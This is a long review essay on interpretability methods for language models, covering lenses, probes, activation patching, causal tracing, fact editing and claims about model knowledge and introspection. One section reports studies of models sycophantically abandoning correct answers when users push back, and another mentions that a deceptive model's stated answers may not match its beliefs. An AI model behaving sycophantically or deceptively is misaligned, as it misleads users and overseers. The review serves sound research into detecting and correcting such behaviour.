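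This evidence doesn't settle whether the English default is a stage that the answer passes through or only the direction an unfinished answer tends toward, so "Llama-2 thinks in English" is too strong. The evidence supports saying that in the model's middle layers, at the token where it is about to answer, the state is closer to the English word than to the word it will produce.

### Early guesses at frequent words

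Whether the next finding appears at all depends on the choice of lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) sorted each model's vocabulary by token frequency in Wikipedia and recorded which token the tuned lens ranked first at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time at the first layer, compared with about 33% in the final predictions. About 80% of those first-layer choices changed by the end. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context comes in.

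The logit lens does not show this pattern. Its top tokens at early layers are mostly not among the thousand most common, probably because the rest of the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens and the lens decodes early states poorly.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens caused the effect. First, they compared each token's average probability at each layer with its average in the final output. The tuned lens matched the final averages, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. Second, they cut the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the tuned lens, but "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. They also argue that a training artefact would appear at every layer, since each layer's lens has the same objective.

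These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens is the better calibrated of the two, but weaker evidence that the model itself is guessing. The lens could create the appearance of guessing even at a layer whose state contains no information about the next token. The best it could do there is output the model's average prediction every time, so it would always rank the most common token first, even if that token made up only 5% of the text. Its average probabilities would match the final ones perfectly, and the effect would fade in later layers as the states became more informative.

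The retraining test is harder to explain this way, but it reduced the weight of only one token, "the". The lens has no separate setting for each token, so learning to favour other common tokens may have raised the probability of "the" as well. A useful control would be to train a tuned lens on states shuffled between texts, so that they contain no information about the next token. If common words dominate there too, we can infer little about what the model is doing from their dominance at layer 1.

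Gupta and colleagues have better evidence about later layers. They took the state from a prompt that asks whether a text is positive or negative and patched it into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens predicted that depth well in three of the four models but failed in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked among the top tokens. The experiment supports the claim that models settle on a set of valid answers before choosing one, but doesn't test the early guesses.

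### Chemical elements

Sometimes a probe can detect a fact well before it appears in the vocabulary readout. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) gave Llama models prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is", with eleven wordings for each of 50 elements. At every layer, they trained a linear regression on the last token's state to predict properties such as atomic number. The regressions already predicted well in the middle layers. But when Lei and Cooper applied the final norm and unembedding to Llama 3 8B's states for magnesium, the token "12" entered the top 50 only in much later layers.

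Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers encode the fact and that later layers put it into words. But the comparison is uneven, because the regression was trained on labelled examples and could use any direction, while the vocabulary reading was untrained and could use only the direction for "12". Also, unless Lei and Cooper kept all eleven prompts for an element together in either the training set or the test set, a regression could do well by detecting magnesium and mapping it to the number given in the training examples.

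A further experiment resolves much of this. In Llama 3.1 70B, Lei and Cooper fitted a spiral-shaped model of how states vary with an element's position in the periodic table. They used it to construct a layer-20 state for an element without using that element's real state. When they patched in states constructed from the best spirals, more than 70% of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct atomic number. Patching worked poorly when they shuffled the atomic numbers before fitting. So the model can turn a structured state at layer 20 of 80 into roughly the right number, although this model was larger than the one whose layers they read through the output vocabulary.

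Depending on how the prompt is worded, the lens can miss a fact even at the last layer. If the prompt is "What is the atomic number of Mg?", the next token is likely to be "The". A perfect reading of the next token would then show "The", regardless of what the model encodes about magnesium. To find the fact this way, a researcher has to choose a prompt and a token position where the model is about to output it.

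### When the choice of lens matters less

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examined whether different models rely on the same parts of a prompt. They removed one sentence at a time from true-or-false questions about a passage, recorded how much the score of "true" changed relative to "false", and correlated these changes between models. With the logit lens, agreement was close to zero for roughly the first half of the layers and rose sharply between 55% and 70% of the way through the network. They saw no sign that using tuned lenses instead significantly affected the results, but they call this comparison exploratory because it used only 100 test prompts and one training run.

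The result makes sense because they compared readings with and without the missing sentence. If a lens favours "true" by a fixed amount at some layer, it does so in both readings, and subtracting one from the other cancels the bias. A correlation also ignores any overall difference in scale. But the English dispute and the early guesses depend on which token ranks first, so a fixed bias towards certain tokens can change the answer.

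## Testing by intervention whether what is read at a site is used

Probes and lenses leave the model unchanged, so they can't show whether it uses the information they find. Patching and steering can, but their results also depend on the site. The site with the most accurate probe may be a poor place to steer, and patching a site can change the model's answer even if that site normally plays no part in producing it.

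### Sycophancy and attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied a form of sycophancy in which a model gives a correct answer, then abandons it when the user disagrees. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA and followed each answer with a mild challenge, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

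In Gemma, linear probes separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses with 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream at layer 15, and with 97.3% accuracy in the MLPs around layer 10. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy. The researchers then steered each kind of site away from sycophancy, along the directions their probes had learned. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after the challenge:

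| What the researchers changed | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| Attention heads, probe directions | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Attention heads, random directions | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| MLP, probe direction | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| MLP, random direction | 45.1 | 42.0 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 46.9 | 39.0 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 48.1 | 48.2 |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering would work. In Gemma, the residual stream had the best probe, but steering it raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, compared with 11 points for steering the heads. In the MLPs of both models, steering along the probe direction did worse than steering along random directions.

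Genadi and colleagues did not tune the sites equally, though. For the heads, they searched over both the steering strength and the number of heads, so they could steer many heads at once. They steered the residual stream at only one layer. In Llama, they also tried steering several MLP layers together, and accuracy fell from 41.5% with one layer to 36.0% with four. But they steered each of the four layers at the strength chosen for steering one layer alone. They also report no results for random directions in the residual stream. Nearly all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 164, a fifth of the benchmark. If the test set was that small, the residual stream's gain in Gemma comes from about seven questions.

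The result also can't show that the heads are the only place to control sycophancy. In Llama, adding a vector v to a head before its output matrix W_O has exactly the same effect as adding W_O v to the residual stream in the middle of that layer:

```
r(l) = h(l-1) + a(l) + W_O v
```

Every steering vector for a head therefore has an equivalent in the residual stream. The probes on the residual stream just didn't find it.

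Some of the improvement in Gemma wasn't a reduction in sycophancy either. From the published rates, we can work out that about 5 of the 11 points came from correct answers that the model kept, and about 6 from wrong answers that it corrected after the challenge. In Llama, the whole gain came from answers it kept. When the researchers used the same settings on a different split of the questions, with a different model as the grader, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 45.7% in Gemma but only from 36.0% to 39.6% in Llama. (The table with these figures calls them sycophancy rates, but the discussion treats higher as better.)

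In two small models, steering a tuned selection of heads reduced sycophancy more than steering one layer of the residual stream or the MLPs, but this result doesn't support the claim that sycophancy is located in the heads.

### Counting objects in images

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* gives a cleaner comparison because it patches and probes the same tokens in every layer. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in synthetic images. The model predicts the count from a summary token called CLS.

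The researchers used one image containing objects A and B, and another containing only A. When they copied A's token from the first image into the second in the middle layers, the predicted count changed from 1 to 2, which would not have happened if the token described only A. Yet probes decode the count poorly from object tokens in these layers and well in the final layers, where patching no longer changes the prediction.

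Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the prediction only in the final layers. Patching earlier layers probably had no effect because attention was still bringing information from the object tokens into CLS, which could override the patch.

The probe test was also harder than the patching test, because the probe had to choose among ten counts, while the patch only had to distinguish one object from two. A token that carried a rough signal such as "there are other objects" could pass the patching test and fail the probe test. Further patches suggest something like this. When the researchers copied the token of a shared rectangle from a four-object image into an image with only the rectangle, the prediction rose to 2 and never reached 4. So "weakly decodable but used" may mean that the model uses a cruder property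 than the one the probe tested for. The experiment covers one small model and 20 pairs of images.

### Answers in a chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have used probes to study when a model settles on its answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that such a probe may instead detect the word the model is about to write. They tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Their probe for the final answer had an accuracy of 18% (about chance level) sixteen tokens before the conclusion first names that answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

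To separate the two explanations, they read the state just before the model named a wrong candidate, at a point where it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate it was about to name and another to predict its final answer:

| Target | Probe accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate named next | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| The final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The final answer was therefore barely decodable at these tokens, if at all. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar pattern.

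Han and colleagues then replaced the layer-20 state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model named the new candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only about two of the 397 cases (0.5%), compared with about one (0.3%) without the swap.

The swap shows that the state controls the next name, which is close to what we would expect, since the model is about to produce that name from it. It is weaker evidence that the state doesn't affect the final answer. The puzzle and all the earlier reasoning were still in the context, so the model could work out the answer again after naming the wrong candidate. Han and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and say it doesn't show that the answer is insensitive to the swap. An earlier steering experiment failed its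 check. Steering the model towards a different candidate at the answer itself, where an effect should have been easiest to get, changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so they drew no causal conclusion from that experiment.

The pattern reversed with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where a probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points and a probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which change caused the reversal. Even in the second experiment, no intervention showed when the model had committed to an answer.

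### How wide a patch is

Researchers often patch several neighbouring layers at once. This makes effects easier to detect, but it makes them harder to locate.

Causal tracing is the best-known example. The researcher runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and then runs it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token in some of the layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

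A single MLP usually adds too little for its restoration to have a visible effect, so researchers restore a window of perhaps five or ten MLPs and assign the result to the layer in the centre. Here is what a window of five would show in three imaginary models:

| What the model needs | Restoring one layer | Restoring five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 only | An effect at layer 8 | Equal effects at layers 6 to 10 |
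| Both layer 6 and layer 9 | No effect at any layer | Effects at layers 7 and 8 only |
| Some of every layer, equally | The same effect at every layer | Weaker effects at both ends |

In the second row, the effect appears at two layers that contribute nothing, because only windows centred on those layers include both layer 6 and layer 9. In the third row, the layers at the ends look less important because no layers come before layer 1, so a window centred on it restores only layers 1 to 3.

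Hase and colleagues found that cutting windows short at the first and last layers distorted results in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. With a window of ten, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only five layers. For many facts the effect therefore seemed to peak at layer 5 or layer 24. With narrower windows, these peaks moved towards the first and last layers. A paper that reports a peak should give the window's width and show whether the peak moves when the width changes.

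### Finding a fact and editing it

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, we might expect edits to work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME, which rewrites a fact by making a small change to the output matrix of one MLP, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of a chosen false answer.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

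Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure is probably just the difference between the last layer and the others, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. If so, tracing would show where the model carries a fact, while editing would show where a change to the weights can alter its answer.

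Diffusion language models start with a row of masked words and fill them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that the strength of causal tracing at each depth matches the success of edits there more closely in some of these models than in others. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early and middle layers, but edits still worked well much deeper in the network.

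Park and Jo checked the causal tracing result in Dream with two other methods, using gradients and switching off MLPs directly. Both closely matched causal tracing, with correlations of 0.98, so the result did not depend on the tracing method. Methods that agree on where a model recalls a fact can still be a poor guide to where to edit it.

The 0.98 correlation in LLaDA is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result because they compared different facts at the same layer, while Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared different layers. Park and Jo also used overlapping windows of four layers, so neighbouring points share most of their layers and the correlation rests on fewer independent points than it seems to. They chose their editing layers by trying them all, which is the safer approach in either case.

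### When later layers compensate

A patch can also have too small an effect, because later layers may repair the damage. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and head B, in a later layer, adds 0.5. When A is silent, B adds 2.5 instead:

```
normal run:                     3 + 0.5 = 3.5
A removed, B free to respond:   0 + 2.5 = 2.5     apparent effect of A: 1
A removed, B held at 0.5:       0 + 0.5 = 0.5     effect of A alone:    3
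```

An experiment that removed only A would measure a third of its normal contribution. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work that found backup components of this kind in language models. BERT's later layers similarly rebuilt some of the part-of-speech information that researchers had removed. After a patch in an early layer, more layers remain that can compensate for it, which tends to make early sites look less important than late ones.

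Holding B fixed, as in the last line, measures what A contributes directly. It also puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself, so both numbers are worth reporting. The free run shows whether the behaviour depends on A overall, and the fixed run shows whether A normally contributes to it.

### A direction that works only when someone patches it

Makelov and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a patch changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This error can happen when a researcher patches a single direction instead of the whole vector.

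Take a site with two coordinates. The first is +1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for the other, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is always 0. The model's output at this site is therefore 0 for both kinds of prompt:

```
prompt A: (1, 0)        prompt B: (-1, 0)        output = second coordinate
```

Now patch from A into B along the diagonal, d = (1, 1)/√2. The patch replaces B's reading along d with A's and leaves the perpendicular direction alone:

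```
patched B = B + ((A - B) · d) × d
          = (-1, 0) + (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2
          = (-1, 0) + (1, 1)
          = (0, 1)
```

The output is now 1. The difference between the prompts came from the first coordinate, and the diagonal carried it into the second.

| What the researcher patches | Patched B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
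| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal has any effect. Someone who tested nothing else would conclude that the model uses the site to determine which kind of prompt it has received.

MLP activations are a likely place for this because the output matrix discards many directions. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 output coordinates, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the activation space have no effect on the MLP's output.

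Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the right name. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

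The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They ran it on the MLP activations in layer 8 and on the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so 0% means no change and anything above 100% means that on average the model now prefers the wrong name:

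| What the researchers patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is what the output matrix discards. Most of the effect vanishes without it, although by itself it does nothing. Patching the whole MLP vector even makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. This is the pattern in the two-coordinate example. In the residual stream, the three main patches give similar results. (Every direction there reaches some later component, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if three important heads ignore it. That is why this part can still have an effect.)

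The residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers pass on at that token goes through it. An MLP reads from the stream, so its activations can vary with the order of the names even if it writes nothing about that order back. The disconnected part's activations differed clearly between the two orders, so a probe there could read the order even though the model discards it.

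Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction with a strong effect. This suggests that the MLP needs to do little for such a direction to exist.

The same mechanism may explain why ROME edits work in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is close to an intervention along one direction of an MLP's activations. When they constructed these interventions in GPT2-XL and removed the disconnected part, the edits almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed in an MLP that doesn't store the fact.

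### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers partly ignore, so a direction the model uses may also have a disconnected part. Losing the effect when that part is removed would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

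Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. It takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, but removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct direction.

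That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define their patches with vectors of length 1. If we rescale it, the whole effect returns:

```
(1, 0, 1) + 4/5 × (0, 2, 1) = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

output = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5
```

Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the drop larger. But the rescaled check isn't much use in this network either, because there is only one output. Every direction that affects the output has the same connected part, so the misleading diagonal also passes the check. Makelov and colleagues also warn that the labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the hidden values turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. The dispute can't be settled with this small network, but the general point about disconnected parts still holds.

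Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is too small. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failed search because DAS has reached about 85% in other work. They also note that reducing the logit difference by about 50% can be trivial if the two names were almost equally probable to begin with. But GPT-2 typically gave the correct name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and the 46.7% reduction lowers that to about 6 times. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several such components together could change the answer.

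The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would change a fact the model recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it might not work for any other pair. In the experiment with names, they had tested the direction on new names and sentences.

Wu and colleagues also ran DAS at more sites in GPT-2. Patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases. The rate was 48% at that layer's attention output, 4% in the MLP activations, and 0% at each of the layer's heads separately. The signal seems to be spread over several heads, so a researcher who patched them one at a time would have missed it.

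The two groups largely agree on the measurements, and much of the dispute is about what to call them. Either way, the 46.7% doesn't show that GPT-2 normally carries the order of the names through this MLP. The −8% for the whole vector is better evidence on that question, because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides a direction into parts. Two effects inside the MLP could still be cancelling each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because a great many MLPs would need to have similar pairs.

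### An order of checks

These experiments suggest the following order for testing whether a model uses what a probe has found:

1. Patch the whole vector at the site, using two inputs that differ only in the property. Both vectors then come from normal runs, which avoids artificial combinations like the diagonal.
2. If nothing changes, apply the same intervention somewhere it ought to work. If it fails there too, the result says nothing about the site. If it works, repeat the original patch with later components held at their normal outputs, to see whether they were compensating.
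3. If the output does change, narrow the patch to one layer and then widen it again. Treat a location as approximate if it moves with the width of the window.
4. Only then search for a direction. Fit it on many inputs, test it on new ones, and compare its effect with that of the whole vector. At an MLP, also remove the part that the output matrix discards. A direction that works much better than the whole vector needs an explanation.
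5. When comparing sites for steering, allow the same number of layers and the same range of strengths at each, choose the settings on separate data, and try random directions of the same length everywhere.
6. Measure the final answer as well as the next token, and check that the intervention hasn't damaged answers it should leave alone.

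## Wording a claim about what a model knows

Papers often say that a model "knows" something because a probe could read it at one site. A probe result supports a narrower claim, and each stronger claim needs further evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable at this site by this probe. | Accuracy on held-out data, compared with a baseline such as shuffled labels |
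| It is decodable at many sites. | The same test at several layers, tokens and components, with the failures reported |
| This component writes it. | Decoding from the component's output, with the residual stream entering the layer as a baseline |
| The model uses it from this site. | Patching or steering there changes behaviour in the expected way |
| The model can report it and apply it in varied tasks. | Correct answers to direct questions, and suitable behaviour in other tasks that depend on it |
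| The model knows or believes it. | Depends on the definition, which is in dispute |

A stronger claim in these rows does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, the vision transformer that counted shapes used information from tokens where probes could barely decode the count.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, show how much these claims can differ. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and trained a linear probe at layer 0 that predicted how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95. When they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the prediction barely changed. It seems to have depended on how far along the movement looked, regardless of the instruction.

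The measurement site may explain this. Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, and their equations suggest that layer 0 is the state before the first block, where attention has not yet combined the images with the instruction. A linear probe there can only add a score for the images to a score for the words, so it can't detect whether they match. A probe at layer 10 did respond to swapped instructions, but only after training on examples of them, and its R² on ordinary data was 0.33.

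The researchers also tried to steer the robot by adding the layer-0 direction, but its actions did not move towards those it should take later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable. Since they added the direction only at layer 0, the result supports only the narrower claim that adding this direction at that layer does not steer the robot towards later actions.

### What belief would require

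Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned.
- **Coherence:** the readings respect logic and survive rewording. If "Paris is in France" scores high, "Paris is not in France" should score low.
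- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation when it decides what to write.

They illustrate use with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If the model uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", shifting that representation towards "false" should make its advice worse.

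Accuracy isn't enough because other properties coincide with truth on any practical test set, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone, and when common facts were negated, their method's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. Use helps to rule out such alternatives but is hard to test. A deceptive model benefits from accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, so its beliefs may not match what it writes.

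Whether a representation meets these standards can depend on where it is measured. The truth probes at early layers of Llama 3.1 8B were accurate on plain facts but incoherent about negations, unlike those at later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow for beliefs at different layers. A model might first compute whether "A" and "B" are true, then compute whether "A and B" is true a few layers later. A method that predicted which layer to measure for each sentence could still be uniform. They don't claim that any current model meets all four requirements.

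### The view that ranking answers is enough

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge without any requirement of use. They say that a model knows a fact to the extent that some scoring method ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones:

```
K = pairs with the correct answer scored higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer
```

An external scorer uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal scorer may use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal scorer gives a clearly higher K than every external scorer.

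The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The external scorers were the model's probability of writing an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal scorer was a linear probe trained on other questions. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external scorer, with gaps ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

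One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
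| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By this definition, Gemma knows the answer perfectly. Yet the probe gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, and even its top answer less than 50%. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement would treat these numbers as degrees of belief, and they would be poor ones.

There are good reasons to use rankings. A model's answer to a single question depends on wording and chance, and people can recognise a word on the tip of their tongue without being able to produce it. Ranking many answers to the same question is also a harder test than sorting true statements from false ones, because a probe might do the sorting by detecting the model's uncertainty.

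But people recognise words themselves, whereas in this experiment a probe that the researchers trained does the recognising. P(True) is a closer parallel because the model itself judges the answer, and it was the best external scorer in every setting. If P(True) ranks the right answer first, it is reasonable to say that the model recognises an answer it rarely writes. If only the probe ranks it first, it is safer to say that the answer's correctness can be decoded from the model's activations.

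### What the 40% gap depends on

Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe per layer on the hidden state for the question and answer together. They chose the best layer on about 200 separate questions, so the choice should not inflate the result. But they don't specify the token position, and they report neither the chosen layer nor the gap at other layers, so we can't tell whether the gap appears throughout the network or only in a few layers.

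The claim that hidden knowledge exists doesn't depend on the choice of layer, because one successful internal scorer is enough. But the size of the gap does, since a probe at another layer would probably give a different K, as would a better external scorer. The 40% is also a relative figure, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

Other work suggests that the choice of layer affects the conclusion. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained linear probes on the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to pick the right option. The probes beat the models' own answers only after the middle layers, so probing only an early layer would have revealed no hidden knowledge.

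*Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It compares probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly from that model's own activations with probes that predict this from another model's activations. If both work equally well, they may only be detecting which questions are easy. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on a model's own activations had almost no advantage in early layers and a growing one in later layers. On mathematical questions, they had no consistent advantage at any depth.

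*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. It asked models to judge whether answers were valid, and compared a probe with the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". The probe ranked answers better by 0.076 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The models' yes-or-no answers were unreliable mainly because of a constant bias towards one answer, which a single correction could repair.

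But a constant bias can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap. They used P(True) only to rank answers, and adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The answers' surface features may be more relevant. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also reports that ten simple surface features can match or beat a probe on new data when models generate the answers themselves. Gekhman and colleagues report no such baseline. Adding one would show how much of the 40% reflects facts the models have stored, much as the wording-only floor did for truth directions.

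On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Luck probably explains few of these cases, because the probe had to rank many answers. The paper's figures imply roughly 200 different candidates for each question about spouses.

Robbani's study of survey opinions shows why a probe that beats the model's own answers isn't enough to establish what the model knows. A probe on one attention head in Mistral-7B predicted demographic groups' answers 21–31% more closely than the model did. But a baseline that averaged other groups' real answers to the same question did better than the probe. The probe also recovered almost none of the groups' order on individual questions. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. So the head carries information about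 survey answers, but "Mistral knows what each group thinks" would be too strong.

### "Know but don't tell"

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave models prompts with either 100 pairs of random codes or 30 documents. The model had to return the code paired with a given one, or answer a question from the one relevant document. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token to predict the position of the relevant item, such as pair 37. They compared the highest probe accuracy at any layer with the share of questions the model answered correctly.

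The probes did better regardless of where the relevant item was in the prompt, and for the codes they were almost perfect. Lu and colleagues conclude that models "know but don't tell". The maximum score over layers supports a narrower claim, that the position of the relevant item is linearly decodable at the last token in at least one layer. Choosing the best layer can inflate that score, but this matters little when the probe is almost perfect.

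The comparison doesn't show that the model knows the answer, because the probe picks one position out of 100, while the model has to copy a code of 32 hexadecimal digits. Suppose a code takes 25 tokens and the model copies each token correctly 99% of the time. It would get only 78% of the codes right, even if it always found the right pair. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing an item's location is different from being able to quote it.

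Reporting only the maximum also hides the layer at which the position becomes decodable. The full curves show that this layer is later when the item is in the middle of the prompt. For the documents, positions where the probe peaked later also tended to have lower answer accuracy. One explanation is that the model locates these items too late, with too few layers left to retrieve the answer. If so, the model isn't withholding an answer it had already retrieved. But some other difficulty with items in the middle could cause both the delay and the errors.

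Patching would help here. A researcher could take the last token's state from a prompt that asks for pair 12 and put it into an otherwise identical prompt that asks for pair 37. If the model then returned the code from pair 12, it would be using information in that state to find the answer.

### Reporting an altered sentence

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can report a change to its own activations. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its residual stream at every word of one sentence, and asked which sentence had been altered. The vector was four times as long as a typical state. Half the vectors represented concepts such as volcanoes and half were random, but the model didn't have to name a concept.

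A linear probe was trained to identify the sentence from the residual stream after block 24, at the last token of the prompt. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Where the researchers added the vector | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After block 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |
| After block 0, the first block | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model can usually report the altered sentence when the change is made earlier (second row), so the first row alone is not enough to conclude that it has little ability to report what a probe can easily read. In this experiment, the conclusion depends on the site of the intervention as well as the site of the probe. The probe also had an advantage, since it learned from 288 labelled trials and the model was given no examples.

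The 89.6% figure also needs careful wording. After OLMo had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe scored 98.3% with injection after block 0, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Before any training, the probe scored 37.2%, so the architecture alone carries a trace of the altered sentence to the last token. Rubin and colleagues argue that a model could learn to report such an easily readable trace without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

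Adding the vector after block 0 also leaves 63 of the 64 blocks to process the altered words. The model may detect that one sentence reads strangely, which is closer to detecting an error in a text than to introspection. The result supports the claim that OLMo 3 32B can usually report which of nine sentences received a strong perturbation near the start of the network.

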